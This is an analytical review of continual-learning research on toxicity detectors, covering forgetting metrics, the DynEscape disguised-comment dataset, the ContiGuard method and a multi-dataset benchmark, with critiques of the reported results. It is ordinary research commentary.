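Replay reduced forgetting in nearly every comparison, and the altered copies reduced it further. However, the size of the accuracy losses is misleading because Senarath and Purohit gave each stage its own labels, so "hateful about religion" and "hateful about gender" were separate categories. A detector that stopped choosing the religion labels would lose all its accuracy on religion, even if it still recognised the comments as hateful.

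After sequential fine-tuning on HateXplain, the detector was probably wrong about every comment from the first four stages and guessed among the three labels of the last one, which would give its final average accuracy of 6.7%. AUC fell by only 3.0 points, but its final average was 52.7%, close to guessing, so the detector had learned little that it could forget.

When only the disguise changes, the labels stay the same and a detector can't fail in this way, so forgetting measured by accuracy should be much smaller than 77 points. The AUC figures are a better guide, although they come from a change in target group rather than spelling.

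AUC can also show whether an update has damaged the detector or only shifted its scores. If accuracy on an old disguise falls but AUC doesn't, the operator may be able to restore much of the accuracy by moving the threshold. Publishing both an accuracy matrix and an AUC matrix would make these cases easy to tell apart.

### Accuracy during an update

The accuracy matrix has one row per stage, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes during a stage. De Lange and colleagues tested image classifiers after every training step (each small adjustment to the network) and found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when training on a new task began, then partly recovered. They call this temporary drop the stability gap.

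To measure it, they record the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time after the network learned it. The average of these is the average minimum accuracy, and they combine it with the accuracy on the newest task:

worst-case accuracy = (1 / T) × R(T, T) + (1 − 1 / T) × average minimum accuracy

Suppose the invented detector's accuracy fell to its lowest values, 55% on A and 60% on B, during stage 3 before recovering to 70% and 79%. The average minimum accuracy would be 57.5%, and worst-case accuracy would be 85 / 3 + (2 / 3) × 57.5 = 66.7%, compared with a final average of 78.0%.

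De Lange and colleagues found a much larger difference on a set of photographs divided into 20 tasks. The final average accuracy was 32.9%, but worst-case accuracy was 4.1% and the average minimum was 0.5%. The drop occurred even though the network stored old examples for replay. Testing only every 1,000 steps gave an average minimum of 3.6%, which is too high but still reveals the problem with far less testing.

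Each of those 20 tasks introduced new labels, which may account for much of the drop. But the researchers also found a stability gap when the labels stayed the same and only the style of image changed, for example from paintings to sketches. In a test with rotated digits, the gap was larger when consecutive tasks differed more. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) studies these gaps in networks that keep training on data from all tasks, so even an operator who stores every old example may not avoid them.

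Other measures describe how deep the drop is or how long it lasts. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the drop by the earlier accuracy, which for A gives (88 − 55) / 88 = 37.5%. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) calculates the area under the forgetting curve by adding up the loss over all training steps. A drop that lasts 1,000 steps therefore counts for more than an equally deep one that lasts ten.

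Many operators can train a copy of the detector and replace the old version only when training is complete, so that users never encounter the temporary drop. The drop matters more for a detector that learns continuously from moderators' decisions while it filters comments. De Lange and colleagues also warn that someone who controls part of the incoming data might cause such a drop on purpose.

### How long a detector lasts, and what recovery costs

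An operator also needs to know how quickly a detector gets worse without updates. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, developed a measure for this in research on malware, where attackers also keep changing their methods. They train a classifier once, test it on each later month separately, and plot the scores. The area under time, or AUT, is the average height of that curve:

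AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

where f(k) is the score in month *k* and N is the number of months. A detector with perfect scores throughout has an AUT of 1. Suppose that A, B and C were the disguises in use in three successive months and the operator stopped updating the invented detector after stage 1. The first row of the matrix gives its scores, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.52, so the AUT is (0.73 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.65. A detector that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT, so the curve itself is still worth publishing.

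Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malware. They trained three classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on the next 24 months. One classifier had an F1 of 0.91 when the training and test sets both mixed apps from all three years, but its AUT over the 24 months was 0.58. For another, the figures were 0.83 and 0.32. The third, a neural network, had the highest AUT at 0.64, but one of the others did better in the first few months. The best choice therefore depended on how soon the operator could retrain.

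They also measured how many newly labelled apps it took to slow the decline. Each month, they labelled a fixed share of the new apps, choosing those the classifier was least certain about, and then retrained it. The results below are for the classifier that started with an AUT of 0.58.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over 24 months | AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 |
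| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the improvement of labelling all of them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day. At that rate, 709 labels would take about nine working days, and 71,988 would take 900, which is longer than the test period.

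For a toxicity detector, the equivalent would be the number of labelled comments needed to raise accuracy on a new disguise to a chosen level, for example from 55% to 80% on C. A researcher could also count the labels needed to restore accuracy on A to 88% after stage 3. The malware figures may not apply to toxicity detectors, because a detector can give a disguised insult a low toxicity score with high confidence. Choosing the comments it is least certain about for labelling would then leave out some of the most useful examples.

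Kang and colleagues come closest to measuring how many labels a detector needs to reach a given accuracy or to recover from forgetting. They retrained ContiGuard with between 20% and 100% of its training data, and it still performed well with 20%, or about 500 texts per perturbation type, but they don't report either number of labels. Neither they nor Senarath and Purohit report the worst accuracy during an update or the area under the curve of accuracy over time, and no other toxicity study appears to.

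### Columns for clean and harmless text

A matrix with a column for each perturbation type also needs one for clean text, because most comments on a platform aren't disguised, and training on disguises can change how a detector handles them. The researcher should fill in this column before stage 1 as well as after every update. Without the earlier score, a loss during the first update will go unnoticed.

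Harmless disguised text needs a separate column because a single accuracy figure combines missed insults with false alarms. In the invented example, accuracy on A fell from 88% to 70% during stage 3. Suppose the detector had correctly classified 88% of the toxic texts and 88% of the harmless ones before that stage. Either of the following changes would produce the same fall.

| After stage 3, type A | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts left alone | Accuracy |
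|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses more insults | 52% | 88% | 70% |
| Detector raises more false alarms | 88% | 52% | 70% |

Only the detector in the first row has forgotten the disguise. The other detector now raises more false alarms on altered text, as Zhu and colleagues' detector did after training on disguised toxic comments alone. Training it on more disguised insults could add to these false alarms. Kang and colleagues disguised the harmless texts in DynEscape the same way as the toxic ones, so the data for this column exist, but they report only the combined accuracy.

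Updates can also change how a detector treats particular groups of people. *HateDebias* (2024) compared methods for reducing bias in hate speech detectors and found that detectors tended to be more biased when they learned about different kinds of bias one after another than when they learned about them together. Average accuracy might not reveal this, but a researcher could check by splitting the harmless column by the group each comment mentions.

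## What happens when nine kinds of disguise arrive in sequence?

Kang and colleagues built the DynEscape dataset to test whether a detector can learn one kind of disguise after another. They published it at the 2026 Web Conference together with ContiGuard, a training method meant to help a detector learn new kinds of disguise without forgetting earlier ones. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) first described the dataset in a preprint, *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, which they withdrew to improve it.

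The preprint is still useful because it gives scores on the original texts and exact scores for individual perturbation types. Its results for existing detectors match the published ones almost exactly, so the test texts appear to be the same. But one important baseline changed by 14 points between the two versions, which affects how well the methods for preventing forgetting seem to work.

### How the texts were made

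Kang and colleagues started with a public Jigsaw dataset of about 223,000 English comments, in which harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost ten to one. They removed personal information, very short repetitive comments and words that a spelling checker didn't recognise, then drew 20,000 toxic and 20,000 harmless comments. The spelling check probably also removed the commenters' own slang and disguises, so a program created nearly all the disguises in DynEscape.

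Altering a random word would often do little to a detector, so the researchers compiled a list of words that affect toxicity scores. They used four sources:

- about 2,900 words from online lists of profanity
- 1,100 words that Perspective flags as toxic on their own
- 1,500 words whose removal lowers Perspective's score on average
- 1,100 words that occur unusually often in toxic comments

For the third source, they calculated

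E(w) = average of [s(t) − s(t without w)] over all comments t that contain w

where s is Perspective's score, and kept words with a positive average. If removing a word lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 in one comment and from 0.5 to 0.4 in another, E is 0.2. For the fourth, they divided the share of comments that contain the word and are toxic by the share expected if the two were unrelated. When half the comments are toxic, this ratio is 1 for a word spread evenly over both kinds and 2 for a word that occurs only in toxic ones. They kept words more than one standard deviation above the mean. The combined list has about 5,600 words, many of which are not insults.

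A program then applied the nine perturbation types, at a stated rate of 20% of the words in a text. It drew from 2,700 look-alike characters and 80,600 abbreviations and slang terms. For the authority type, a language model wrote self-introductions for 3,300 expert roles. Kang and colleagues call this type exploratory because they designed it with language models in mind and did not find commenters using it.

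The program tested the altered texts on detectors, including the language model Llama 3, and kept those the detectors misclassified. According to Kang and colleagues' preprint, if a detector still classified a text correctly, the program altered that text again. This may explain why some examples look heavily damaged. In one, the program changed five of the seven words shown, including "Your edit to", which became "Yoru edti ot".

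Each of the nine perturbation types has 2,584 texts for training, 430 for validation (choosing when to stop training) and 1,294 for testing, or 38,772 in total. Half are toxic, and the program altered the harmless half in the same way. The types don't share comments, which avoids leaks between training and test sets but means that a difference between two types may come from the comments rather than the disguise. For example, Perspective was 94.3% accurate on the originals of the look-alike texts but only 84.9% accurate on the originals of the texts with missing letters.

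People checked 50 texts of each type in the dataset and found that all 450 alterations fitted the definition of their type. Three master's students also rated how well 50 texts per type preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.88. These checks matter because Zhu and colleagues found many invalid examples among texts that programs had generated to fool toxicity detectors. But the students compared each disguised text with its original, and someone who has seen the original can recognise an obscure abbreviation that they would not understand in a comment thread. A better check would show people only the disguised text and ask whether it is toxic.

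### Existing detectors

The first experiment tested nine existing detectors without further training. They were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, three versions of Detoxify, ToxBERT and ToxRoBERTa from research on implied hate, and Paradetox and DeTox from research on rewriting toxic text. Their accuracy fell by between 14.4% and 35.8% in relative terms.

The last column shows what fraction of its advantage over guessing each detector lost. The original scores for Paradetox and DeTox are calculated from their published relative drops.

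| Detector | Original text | Disguised text | Relative drop | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxBERT | 72.1% | 61.7% | 14.4% | 47% |
| OpenAI moderation | 83.6% | 62.5% | 25.2% | 63% |
| Perspective | 87.4% | 64.7% | 25.9% | 61% |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87.1% | 63.9% | 26.6% | 63% |
| DeTox | 81.6% | 58.5% | 28.3% | 73% |
| Detoxify, original | 89.5% | 62.8% | 29.8% | 68% |
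| Detoxify, unbiased | 85.8% | 57.9% | 32.5% | 78% |
| ToxRoBERTa | 82.8% | 54.7% | 34.0% | 86% |
| Paradetox | 86.9% | 55.8% | 35.8% | 84% |

ToxBERT has the smallest drop mainly because it had the least to lose. Perspective scored higher than ToxBERT on both kinds of text.

Abbreviations were the hardest type, and no existing detector scored above 59% on them. The effect of the other types varied widely between detectors. A respectable self-introduction lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's service by less than 5 percentage points and Perspective's by 21. The multilingual version of Detoxify scored 82.5% on look-alike characters, while the original version scored 57.0%. The multilingual version's tokenizer may convert many of these characters back to ordinary letters. If so, operators of other detectors could get much of the same benefit by converting the characters before running the detector.

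All these scores are lower than they would be on unselected disguises. The effect is clearest for Llama 3, which Kang and colleagues used as a filter. In the preprint, its accuracy was 84.9% on the original texts and 40.4% on the disguised ones, well below guessing. The filter's effect on the other detectors depends on how similar their errors are to Llama 3's. Perspective is also at a disadvantage because two of the four word lists consist of words that affect its scores.

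The published table compares these detectors with ContiGuard, which was 86.5% accurate on disguised text. ContiGuard had trained on 23,256 texts with the same nine kinds of disguise, while the other detectors, as far as is publicly known, had trained on none of them. An ordinary BERT detector that trained on the same texts all at once reached 85.9%. So nearly all of ContiGuard's 22-point lead over Perspective comes from having seen these disguises before, rather than from its design.

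### Training on one type and testing on the others

In the second experiment, Kang and colleagues trained nine BERT detectors, each on the 2,584 texts of one perturbation type, and tested every detector on all nine types. The averages below come from the full results in their preprint.

| Trained on | Same type | Other character- and word-level types | Other sentence-level types |
|---|---|---|---|
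| Insert | 81.2% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Remove | 84.9% | 74.0% | 50.2% |
| Repeat | 83.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Swap | 85.8% | 62.0% | 50.1% |
| Look-alike | 81.0% | 61.9% | 50.5% |
| Mask | 84.1% | 73.2% | 50.0% |
| Abbreviate | 80.5% | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Distract | 90.8% | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Authority | 92.7% | 57.7% | 89.7% |

On average, a detector was 85.0% accurate on the type of disguise it was trained on and 61.8% accurate on the others. The two sentence-level types are almost interchangeable, since both put unrelated text in front of the comment. Learning any of the seven character- or word-level types didn't help at all with these two.

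Some types of disguise are much more useful to learn than others, and the benefit often goes only one way. A detector trained on missing letters was 79.5% accurate on inserted symbols, but one trained on inserted symbols was only 61.7% accurate on missing letters. If these results held up, an operator with time to label only one kind of disguise would do better to choose missing letters or masking than repeated letters.

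However, the results for repeated letters look suspicious. This detector scored exactly 50.00% on five of the other eight types. Since half the texts were toxic and half were harmless, it almost certainly gave every text the same label. AUC would show whether it only needed a different threshold, but Kang and colleagues report only accuracy. They also trained each detector only once, so an unlucky run could have produced this pattern.

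The experiment understates how well detectors would transfer in practice. These detectors began as general language models and learned about toxicity only from a few thousand comments, all disguised the same way. An operator would normally start with a detector that already works on clean text.

In the preprint, a single detector trained on all nine types averaged 86.3% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the nine separate detectors, and did better on every type except authority. BERT therefore has enough capacity to handle all nine disguises at once, so any large loss in the sequential test has to come from learning them one at a time.

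### Nine stages in four orders

In the main experiment, a BERT detector trained on one perturbation type per stage. Its score after each stage was its average accuracy on the types seen so far. Kang and colleagues used four orders. The first goes from character-level to sentence-level types: insert, repeat, swap, remove, look-alike, mask, abbreviate, authority and distract. The second reverses that order. The third shuffles types within each level, and the fourth shuffles them across levels.

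The researchers compared ContiGuard with joint training, sequential fine-tuning and eight existing methods, most of which they had to adapt from other tasks. The first two columns of scores are averages over the four orders.

| Method | How it tries to prevent forgetting | After stage 1 | After stage 9 | Lowest and highest order, stage 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContiGuard | Adds a language model's notes and replays old examples | 87.17% | 86.47% | 85.67–87.58% |
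| Joint training | Trains on the data of all stages so far | 84.14% | 85.88% | 85.51–86.31% |
| GEM | Adjusts updates that would raise errors on stored examples | 83.94% | 80.99% | 80.23–82.03% |
| CEAR | Augments stored examples and learns a typical pattern for each class | 84.35% | 80.60% | 77.01–82.71% |
| SOYO | Summarises the data of each stage to help choose suitable parameters | 80.47% | 80.07% | 79.98–80.18% |
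| EWC | Limits changes to parameters that mattered for earlier types | 84.66% | 79.32% | 75.43–81.80% |
| EPI | Adds separate parameters for each type and guesses which to use | 84.12% | 79.20% | 79.03–79.50% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | Does nothing | 84.23% | 78.26% | 74.08–80.49% |
| LFL | Penalises differences between the old and new detector | 83.46% | 78.15% | 74.19–79.85% |
| LWF | Also trains on labels that the old detector gives to new texts | 83.46% | 72.30% | 65.40–76.56% |
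| DUCT | Merges networks saved at different stages | 78.75% | 62.98% | 56.81–68.01% |

Sequential fine-tuning finished 7.6 points below joint training, and GEM recovered only about a third of that gap. Three of the eight existing methods finished below sequential fine-tuning. DUCT and SOYO were already 4 to 5 points behind most of the others after stage 1, when there was nothing to forget, so their low scores partly reflect how poorly the adapted versions learn any disguise.

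#### How much the order matters

Sequential fine-tuning scored 74.08% in the reversed order and 80.49% in the order shuffled across levels. Five existing methods beat it on average, but all by less than this 6.4-point difference. The order also changes which method looks best. CEAR beat GEM by 2.2 points in the first order, but in the third, CEAR scored 4.2 points below GEM and also did worse than sequential fine-tuning.

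EPI and SOYO hardly varied across the four orders, probably because they are designed to select parameters suited to each input, so later training interferes less with what they learned earlier. An operator who can't predict the next disguise might prefer such a method to one that does slightly better on average but much worse in a bad order. But four orders are too few to show how badly a method can do, since nine types can arrive in 362,880 orders.

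Joint training gives a rough idea of how much of this variation is chance. By stage 9 it has been trained on the same data whatever the order, so its score should not change, yet it ranged from 85.51% to 86.31%. Differences of less than a point in this experiment therefore mean little. ContiGuard led joint training by an average of 0.59 points, and by only 0.04 and 0.03 in the first and third orders.

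The paper marks ContiGuard's final score as a statistically significant improvement (p < 0.001). But all the experiments used one random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training texts. A significance test on one run can account for the choice of test texts, but it can't show whether ContiGuard would still be ahead if Kang and colleagues retrained everything with a different seed.

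#### Scores for individual types

Kang and colleagues' preprint gives the final accuracy on each type of disguise for the first order. The averages for EWC, LWF and EPI are the same in the published paper, so these scores probably still hold.

| Stage and type | Joint training | EWC | EPI | LWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Insert | 85.4% | 79.2% | 71.6% | 79.7% |
| 2 Repeat | 84.4% | 59.4% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
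| 3 Swap | 86.2% | 80.0% | 70.3% | 76.1% |
| 4 Remove | 86.6% | 81.1% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| 5 Look-alike | 81.8% | 77.1% | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| 6 Mask | 85.1% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| 7 Abbreviate | 84.1% | 79.4% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| 8 Authority | 92.5% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| 9 Distract | 91.1% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 57.4% |
| Average | 86.3% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 72.3% |

EWC and EPI have almost the same average but different weaknesses. EWC finished with only 59.4% on repeated letters, though it had probably learned them well at stage 2, since a detector trained on that type alone reached 83.9%. EPI still did well on repeated letters but did poorly on inserted, swapped and missing ones. It has to predict which type of disguise a comment uses before choosing parameters, and these three may be easy to confuse.

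LWF failed in a different way. It scored worst on the type it had just learned, so forgetting can't be the cause. Its intransigence at stage 9, which is how far it falls below joint training on the newest type, is about 34 points. The second experiment suggests that wrong training labels are the cause. When a new type arrives, LWF uses the old detector to label the new texts and trains the new detector partly on those labels. A detector trained only on character- and word-level disguises scores about 50% on sentence-level ones, so about half of these labels would be wrong.

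One example in the preprint illustrates ordinary forgetting. DynDetect, the method Kang and colleagues proposed, recognised the "Yoru edti ot" comment as toxic when it learned swapped letters at stage 3, and still did through stage 7. After it trained on respectable self-introductions at stage 8, it missed the same comment.

#### A baseline that changed

Sequential fine-tuning finished the first order at 65.64% in the preprint and 79.49% in the published paper. LFL, EWC, LWF and EPI have the same final scores in both, apart from rounding.

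In the preprint, the detector ended with 92% on each of the two sentence-level types and an average of 58% on the other seven. A detector trained only on the last type does about as well, so this one had forgotten nearly everything else. On the preprint's figures, every method in the comparison was better than doing nothing, LWF by almost 7 points. On the published figures, forgetting was much milder, and LWF was 7 points worse than doing nothing with the disguises in that order.

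The published figure looks more consistent with the rest of the experiment. LFL scores 79.48%, 74.19%, 79.07% and 79.85% in the four orders, and sequential fine-tuning scores 79.49%, 74.08%, 78.95% and 80.49%. The close match suggests that the published baseline used the same training settings as LFL, and that LFL's penalty was too weak to make much difference. The preprint's baseline may have used other settings, such as a higher learning rate or longer training on each type. If such a choice can move the baseline by 14 points, any method's gains over it depend heavily on how carefully the researcher tuned it.

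### How ContiGuard works

ContiGuard adds three things to a BERT detector. First, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, writes notes on what a disguised comment may mean and which parts might be toxic. The detector receives these notes along with the comment.

The second part works on the features, the numbers BERT uses to represent a text. ContiGuard estimates how much each feature contributes to the toxic and non-toxic labels. It tries to strengthen the features that separate the two labels, and trains the detector to give a near-random answer from the others so that it can relearn them.

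The third part is replay of a few representative examples of each earlier type of disguise. An extra penalty keeps the detector's features for these examples similar to those the previous version produced.

Kang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Version of ContiGuard | After stage 1 | After stage 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.17% | 86.47% |
| Without the language model's notes | 83.11% | 81.97% |
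| Without the work on features | 86.20% | 85.71% |
| Without stored examples | 87.17% | 84.67% |
| Without keeping old features similar | 87.17% | 84.87% |

The notes matter most to ContiGuard's performance. Without them, it scored one point above GEM and almost four points below joint training. It also scored slightly below DynDetect, the preprint's much simpler replay method, which averaged 82.90% over the same orders. These two results come from different versions of the experiment, so their ranking could easily change, but there is no sign that the more elaborate training improves on plain replay.

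The notes seem to help mainly by making disguised comments easier to understand at every stage, rather than by preventing forgetting. If they prevented much forgetting, their benefit should grow as the detector has more to remember. But they added 4.1 points after stage 1, when there was nothing to forget, and 4.5 after stage 9. In between, the gain varied from 3.3 to 5.7 points without growing steadily.

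Stored examples seem to help more by reducing forgetting, since removing them did not lower the score at stage 1 but lowered it by 1.8 points at stage 9. Even without them, ContiGuard beat every existing method by more than 3 points. Kang and colleagues conclude from their results that general methods for continual learning suit this task badly. But the existing methods were tested without the notes, which account for most of ContiGuard's lead.

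GPT-4o-mini did not detect these disguises well by itself. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% on the original texts to 69.5% on the disguised ones. BERT without notes had been trained on the nine types, and GPT-4o-mini had more general knowledge of language, which probably explains why the combination did better than either. An operator who could afford a stronger language model might not need the BERT detector.

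#### A problem in the formulas

Removing the part of the method that works on features lowered the final score by 0.8 points, about as much as the score for joint training varied by chance. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that this part does what Kang and colleagues intend. To strengthen useful features, they reverse the sign of every number in the feature vector f and train the classifier to give the reversed vector the same label as the original.

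As printed, the formulas use the same linear classifier for both f and −f. It calculates w·f + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and labels the text toxic if the result is positive. For a toxic text to get the right label both ways, w·f + b and −w·f + b must both be positive, so b must be positive. For a harmless text, both must be negative, so b must be negative. No value of b satisfies both conditions, so the added term works against ordinary training. In small amounts, it may still help by stopping the detector from becoming overconfident. The code could also differ from the printed formulas.

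### Disguises that people wrote

The tests so far use disguises from one program, with the same nine types in training and testing. To see whether ContiGuard works beyond them, Kang and colleagues trained it on DynEscape and tested it on NoisyHate, which contains spellings that people had used online. ContiGuard had the highest accuracy of the methods they compared, ahead of GPT-4o-mini (80.1%) and well ahead of the best detector in the NoisyHate paper (67.2%).

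This is the strongest evidence in the study that training on artificial disguises helps with real ones. But the comparison with the 67.2% detector has the same weakness as the first experiment, because ContiGuard had trained on thousands of disguised comments. The result shows that the final detector generalises to human spellings. It doesn't show that the detector remembers old disguises while learning new ones, because NoisyHate mixes its perturbation types and has no stages.

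When Kang and colleagues varied the amount of training data from DynEscape, ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate with roughly 20% to 60% of the data than with all of it. They suggest that the disguises in DynEscape are more extreme than the ones people write, so a detector that fits them closely adapts less well to milder ones. That seems plausible, and it means a higher score on DynEscape doesn't always mean a better detector for a real platform. Researchers who use DynEscape to choose between two methods should also compare them on human-written text.

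Smaller training sets also shorten training, which took about nine minutes per perturbation type with 20% of the data. The language model requires more computation, because ContiGuard needs a note for every comment it judges. To reduce this, Kang and colleagues tested a version that learns from the notes but works without them afterwards. It handles about 220 comments a second and still beat GPT-4o-mini on NoisyHate.

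In at least one case, the lighter version forgot more than the complete one. It detected a comment with look-alike characters at first but missed it after training on inserted symbols, while the complete version still caught it with the help of a note. The notes can describe the same insult in the same words whatever the disguise, which would connect examples that BERT otherwise treats as unrelated. A single comment doesn't show how often this happens.

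### An invented history

DynEscape is easier for a detector than a real platform in several ways. Each new disguise arrives on its own, with 2,584 labelled training texts, half of them toxic. DynEscape also marks when each new stage begins. On a platform, old and new disguises arrive mixed with much more clean text, and somebody has to notice a new disguise before anyone can label it. *DriftGuard* (Xin, 2026) includes the step of noticing new disguises by combining several monitors with selective updates of the detector.

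In other respects the test may be too hard. The four orders aren't based on records of user behaviour, and nothing suggests that people stop inserting symbols once they discover repeated letters. If old disguises keep appearing in the traffic, moderators will keep labelling them, and later training data will include them without any special method to prevent forgetting. Fine-tuning on one type of disguise at a time leaves out this repeated exposure. How much a platform's detector would forget depends on how quickly old disguises disappear and whether they come back, which DynEscape can't measure.

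Kang and colleagues do not report backward transfer, and readers cannot calculate it from the published averages and final accuracies. The closest measure they give is the share of important features that the network keeps, which stayed above 80% for ContiGuard. But a detector could keep most of its features and still change its decision on many comments.

The missing numbers would take little computing to produce. Kang and colleagues promised in their preprint to release the code and dataset on GitHub, and BERT is small enough to train on one graphics processor. Someone with the data could run the nine stages with several seeds and publish the full accuracy matrix, including the columns for clean and harmless text. Adding GPT-4o-mini's notes to each rival method would take more work, but it would settle most of the doubt about ContiGuard's lead.

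## What happens when sources and definitions of toxicity also change?

In DynEscape, only the disguise changes between stages. The comments all come from one dataset, and the definition of toxicity stays the same. An operator may also have to move a detector to a new site, add data that others labelled by different rules, or rewrite its own policy. *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) combines existing English datasets into a benchmark for these changes.

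### 84 yes-or-no tasks

Omrani and colleagues treated each label in each dataset as a separate task, such as deciding whether a comment is an insult. The 84 tasks cover 15 annotation schemes (sets of labels with rules for applying them) and eight sources of text. A detector trains on 26 of these tasks, called upstream tasks, one after another.

| Stages | Text | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Wikipedia comments, 2004–2015 | Personal attack, attack on a third party, attack on the recipient |
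| 4–8 | Civil Comments, from news sites | Threat, insult, toxicity, identity attack, obscenity |
| 9–10 | Tweets, March–April 2017 | Abusive, hateful |
| 11–12 | Posts on Gab, 2018 | Human degradation, vulgarity |
| 13–20 | Comments on a Canadian newspaper's site | Eight labels, including hostile, dismissive and sarcastic |
| 21 | Dynabench hate data, written to fool a model | Hate |
| 22–24 | Reddit posts | Abuse of a person, of an identity, of an affiliation |
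| 25–26 | Tweets, 2020–2021 | Offensive, hateful |

The other 58 tasks, called downstream tasks, test how quickly the detector learns something new. After stage 26, a separate copy of the detector trains on each task with very few labelled examples. In most of these tasks, the detector must identify which group a text attacks. Eight of them come from HateCheck, but none tests HateCheck's altered spellings separately.

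The benchmark orders its stages by when researchers published the datasets, not by when people wrote the text. The downstream tasks are meant to represent new forms of abuse, but one uses posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront that go back to 2002, two years before the oldest Wikipedia comments. The benchmark therefore can't show how long a detector stays effective as language changes.

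### Instant, final and few-shot AUC

*Learn Continually, Generalize Rapidly* (Jin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the three scores for language tasks in general. Omrani and colleagues calculate them with AUC because problematic text is rare in most of the datasets. In an accuracy matrix filled with AUC scores for the upstream tasks, instant AUC is the average of the diagonal and final AUC is the average of the last row. The average forgetting is instant AUC minus final AUC. Few-shot AUC is the average over the downstream tasks, after training on a few examples of each. The main experiment uses 16 "shots", which in Jin and colleagues' version means 16 examples of each class.

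### How much the detectors kept

All the detectors start from BART, a pretrained language model. The simplest design inserts small networks called adapters after each of BART's layers and trains only the adapters and the classification layer.

The other design uses a hypernetwork, a second network that generates the adapters' weights from a description of the task. This description is the average of numerical representations of the task's training texts. Jin and colleagues developed a regularised version to reduce forgetting. Before each new task, it records the weights θ̂(j) the hypernetwork currently generates for each earlier task *j*. During training, it repeatedly picks an earlier task, generates its weights θ(j) again and adds the penalty ‖θ(j) − θ̂(j)‖² to the training error. The operator must store a description of each old task, but none of the old comments.

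| Detector | Instant AUC | Final AUC | Few-shot AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, trained afresh for each task | 0.879 | – | 0.806 |
| Hypernetwork, trained afresh for each task | 0.870 | – | 0.786 |
| Adapter, sequential fine-tuning | 0.882 | 0.518 | 0.765 |
| Hypernetwork, sequential fine-tuning | 0.878 | 0.617 | 0.772 |
| Hypernetwork with EWC | 0.881 | 0.676 | 0.766 |
| Regularised hypernetwork | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.819 |
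| Adapter, joint training | – | 0.873 | 0.816 |
| Hypernetwork, joint training | – | 0.834 | 0.796 |

The instant scores are nearly identical, so experience of earlier tasks made almost no difference when training data was plentiful. The final scores vary far more. The plain adapter ended with a score close to chance, while the regularised hypernetwork lost only 0.090.

Part of the hypernetwork's advantage is that it receives a description of its task, while the plain adapter appears to use one classification layer for everything, with no indication of which definition applies. A fairer comparison is between the hypernetwork with and without regularisation, where regularisation raises the final AUC from 0.617 to 0.792. An operator can tell a detector which policy to apply, but comments aren't labelled with the disguise they use, so this method would first have to guess the type of disguise,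 as EPI did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

The plain adapter's decline may also look worse than it was. No training followed stage 26, so the instant and final AUC for that stage's task should be the same, but the appendix gives 0.927 and 0.771. The regularised hypernetwork's two figures nearly match, at 0.947 and 0.945. Omrani and colleagues don't explain the plain adapter's gap, but they may have scored two different saved versions of the model.

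### The same text with a different label

The last two stages show why a change of definition causes so much forgetting. Both use the same collection of tweets. The test set contains 1,247 offensive tweets and 170 hateful ones, so at least 86% of the offensive tweets are not hateful. At stage 25, the plain adapter learned to give offensive tweets high scores and reached an AUC of 0.977. At stage 26, most of those tweets became examples not to flag. The adapter's AUC for offensive tweets ended at 0.392, which is worse than guessing.

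Something similar probably happened to the "abusive" label from stage 9, whose AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.165. But AUC for threats fell only from 0.987 to 0.864. The final dataset's definition of hate includes threatening people because of their identity, so the last stage may have reinforced the threat label.

These losses differ from forgetting a disguise because the correct answer can change when the definition does. "Id10t" is still an insult after a detector learns about look-alike characters, so failing to flag it is an error. But an operator that narrows its policy from offensive to hateful language wants the detector to stop flagging many of the old examples, and final AUC counts this as a loss. Final AUC is more relevant to a company that has to apply several policies at once, such as one running sites with different rules.

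Detection can also get worse when the source of the data changes. The last task the plain adapter learned was recognising hateful tweets, yet its AUC on the hateful tweets from 2017 fell from 0.863 to 0.477. Both datasets label tweets as hateful, but they differ in date, collection method and labelling rules, and the benchmark can't separate the effects of these differences.

Even the regularised hypernetwork had trouble when several labels applied to the same text. The table shows its AUC on the three Reddit labels in two experiments with different task orders.

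| Label | Publication order, instant | Publication order, final | Random order, instant | Random order, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a person | 0.881 | 0.613 | 0.881 | 0.609 |
| Abuse of an identity | 0.796 | 0.567 | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Abuse of an affiliation | 0.883 | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.643 |

Of the three labels, the model retained only the one it learned last, which was affiliation in the publication-order experiment and identity in the random-order experiment. This is probably because the hypernetwork identifies a task by its average training text, and these three tasks share the same posts, so their descriptions are almost identical. Jin and colleagues' original version also includes the examples' labels in the description, which might help tell the tasks apart.

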